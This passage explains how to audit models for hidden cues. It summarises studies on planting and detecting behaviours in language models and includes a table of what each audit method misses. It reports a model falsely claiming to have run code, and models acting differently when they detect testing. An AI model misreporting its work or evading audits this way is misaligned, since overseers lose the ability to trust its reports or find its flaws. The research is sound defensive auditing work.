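AuditBench's detection rates help the company only if the cues in its own model are about as hard to find as planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that unplanted cues may be harder to find, because briefly training a model on one behaviour changes a small part of it that is fairly easy to interpret. A cue that a network learns while training on its main task may leave a less distinct trace.

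The training material can also give a planted behaviour away. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) planted false facts in models by training them on invented documents. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the planted one. The researchers attribute this to quirks in the documents and recommend that future documents not describe the facts as surprising. The company's old complaints contain no such giveaway, because nobody wrote them to teach a network about anger.

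Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method matters. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They then used an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, to help identify the behaviour.

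This succeeded in 41.1% of tests on models trained directly, but in only 16.3% when a second model had learned the behaviour solely from the first model's answers. Success was also low when the researchers worked the behaviour into a stage of the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how natural cues arise. If an audit with a 16.3% detection rate found nothing, the company's estimate of the chance of a hidden cue would fall only from 20% to about 17%.

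However, planted behaviours aren't always easier to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained models to use misleading shortcuts in medical questions, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Some training methods also damaged the models' general abilities. Models with the racial bias revealed more about it when they had kept more of their medical knowledge, but models biased towards diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis revealed less when they had kept better chat abilities. All three internal tools helped to uncover the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made a bias about age harder to identify.

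Researchers can also test an audit method on behaviour that nobody planted. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained only a fraction of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a behaviour. This limited training should be enough to bring out the behaviour if the model already has a hidden tendency towards it.

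One test used Gemma 3 27B, whose replies start to sound distressed after several turns of conversation. Training 15–25% of the adjustable parameters brought out this style about as strongly as training all of them. Two comparison models that don't normally write this way needed a larger share. Another test used Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes falsely reports having run code. Training 5% of the parameters produced 64% of the full effect for these false reports, but none of the effect for lashing out angrily at users.

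An earlier search had found prompts that triggered the false reports but none that triggered angry outbursts, so the two methods agree. Both could still be wrong about the anger, because an untried prompt might provoke it. Kane and colleagues didn't establish how often their method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm, and the method requires examples of whatever behaviour the auditor suspects.

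A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, so an audit that finds nothing may not predict how the model behaves in ordinary use.

The complaints company can get a more relevant detection rate by planting cues itself. It could train 20 versions of its classifier on letters after changing some of the urgency marks, for example by marking apologetic letters as less urgent in one version and sarcastic letters as more urgent in another. It should mix these with 20 versions that have no added cue and give them all to auditors who don't know which is which. If the auditors find 14 of the 20 planted cues, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 85%. The versions without an added cue are a less certain test of false alarms, because they may contain natural cues that the auditors are right to report.

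### What each method can miss

A clean result is evidence only about what the method tests. The table compares the main methods by the access they need, what they test and their typical errors.

| Method | Access needed | Question it answers | Typical false positive | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired input test | Inputs and outputs | Does changing this property change the output? | The rewrite also changed the facts, or any rewording would have had the same effect | Properties nobody tested, and rare effects |
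| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | Can one read this property from the activations? | The probe detects topic or vocabulary, or has memorised examples | Information in a form the probe can't read |
| Steering or ablation | Ability to change activations | Does changing this direction change the output? | The change disrupts the model or affects other concepts | The wrong direction, layer or strength |
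| Attribution map | Outputs for many altered inputs, or the model's internals | Which parts of this input mattered? | The map highlights a cue the model ignores | Cues that are absent from the inspected inputs or spread throughout them |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations for many inputs | Which recurring features might matter? | A feature has a misleading name or matches the output by chance | Cues that the learned features leave out |
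| Natural language autoencoder | Activations and a lot of computing power | What might this activation represent? | The description contains plausible but invented details | Cues at words for which nobody requested a description |
| Comparison before and after training | Both versions of the model | What did the training change? | A harmless change looks like a new cue | Cues that the model had before the training |
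| Auditing agent | Conversation, sometimes also activations | What unexpected behaviour can an investigator find? | The model admits to a problem it doesn't have, or the agent misreads the evidence | Behaviour that appears only in situations the agent doesn't try |
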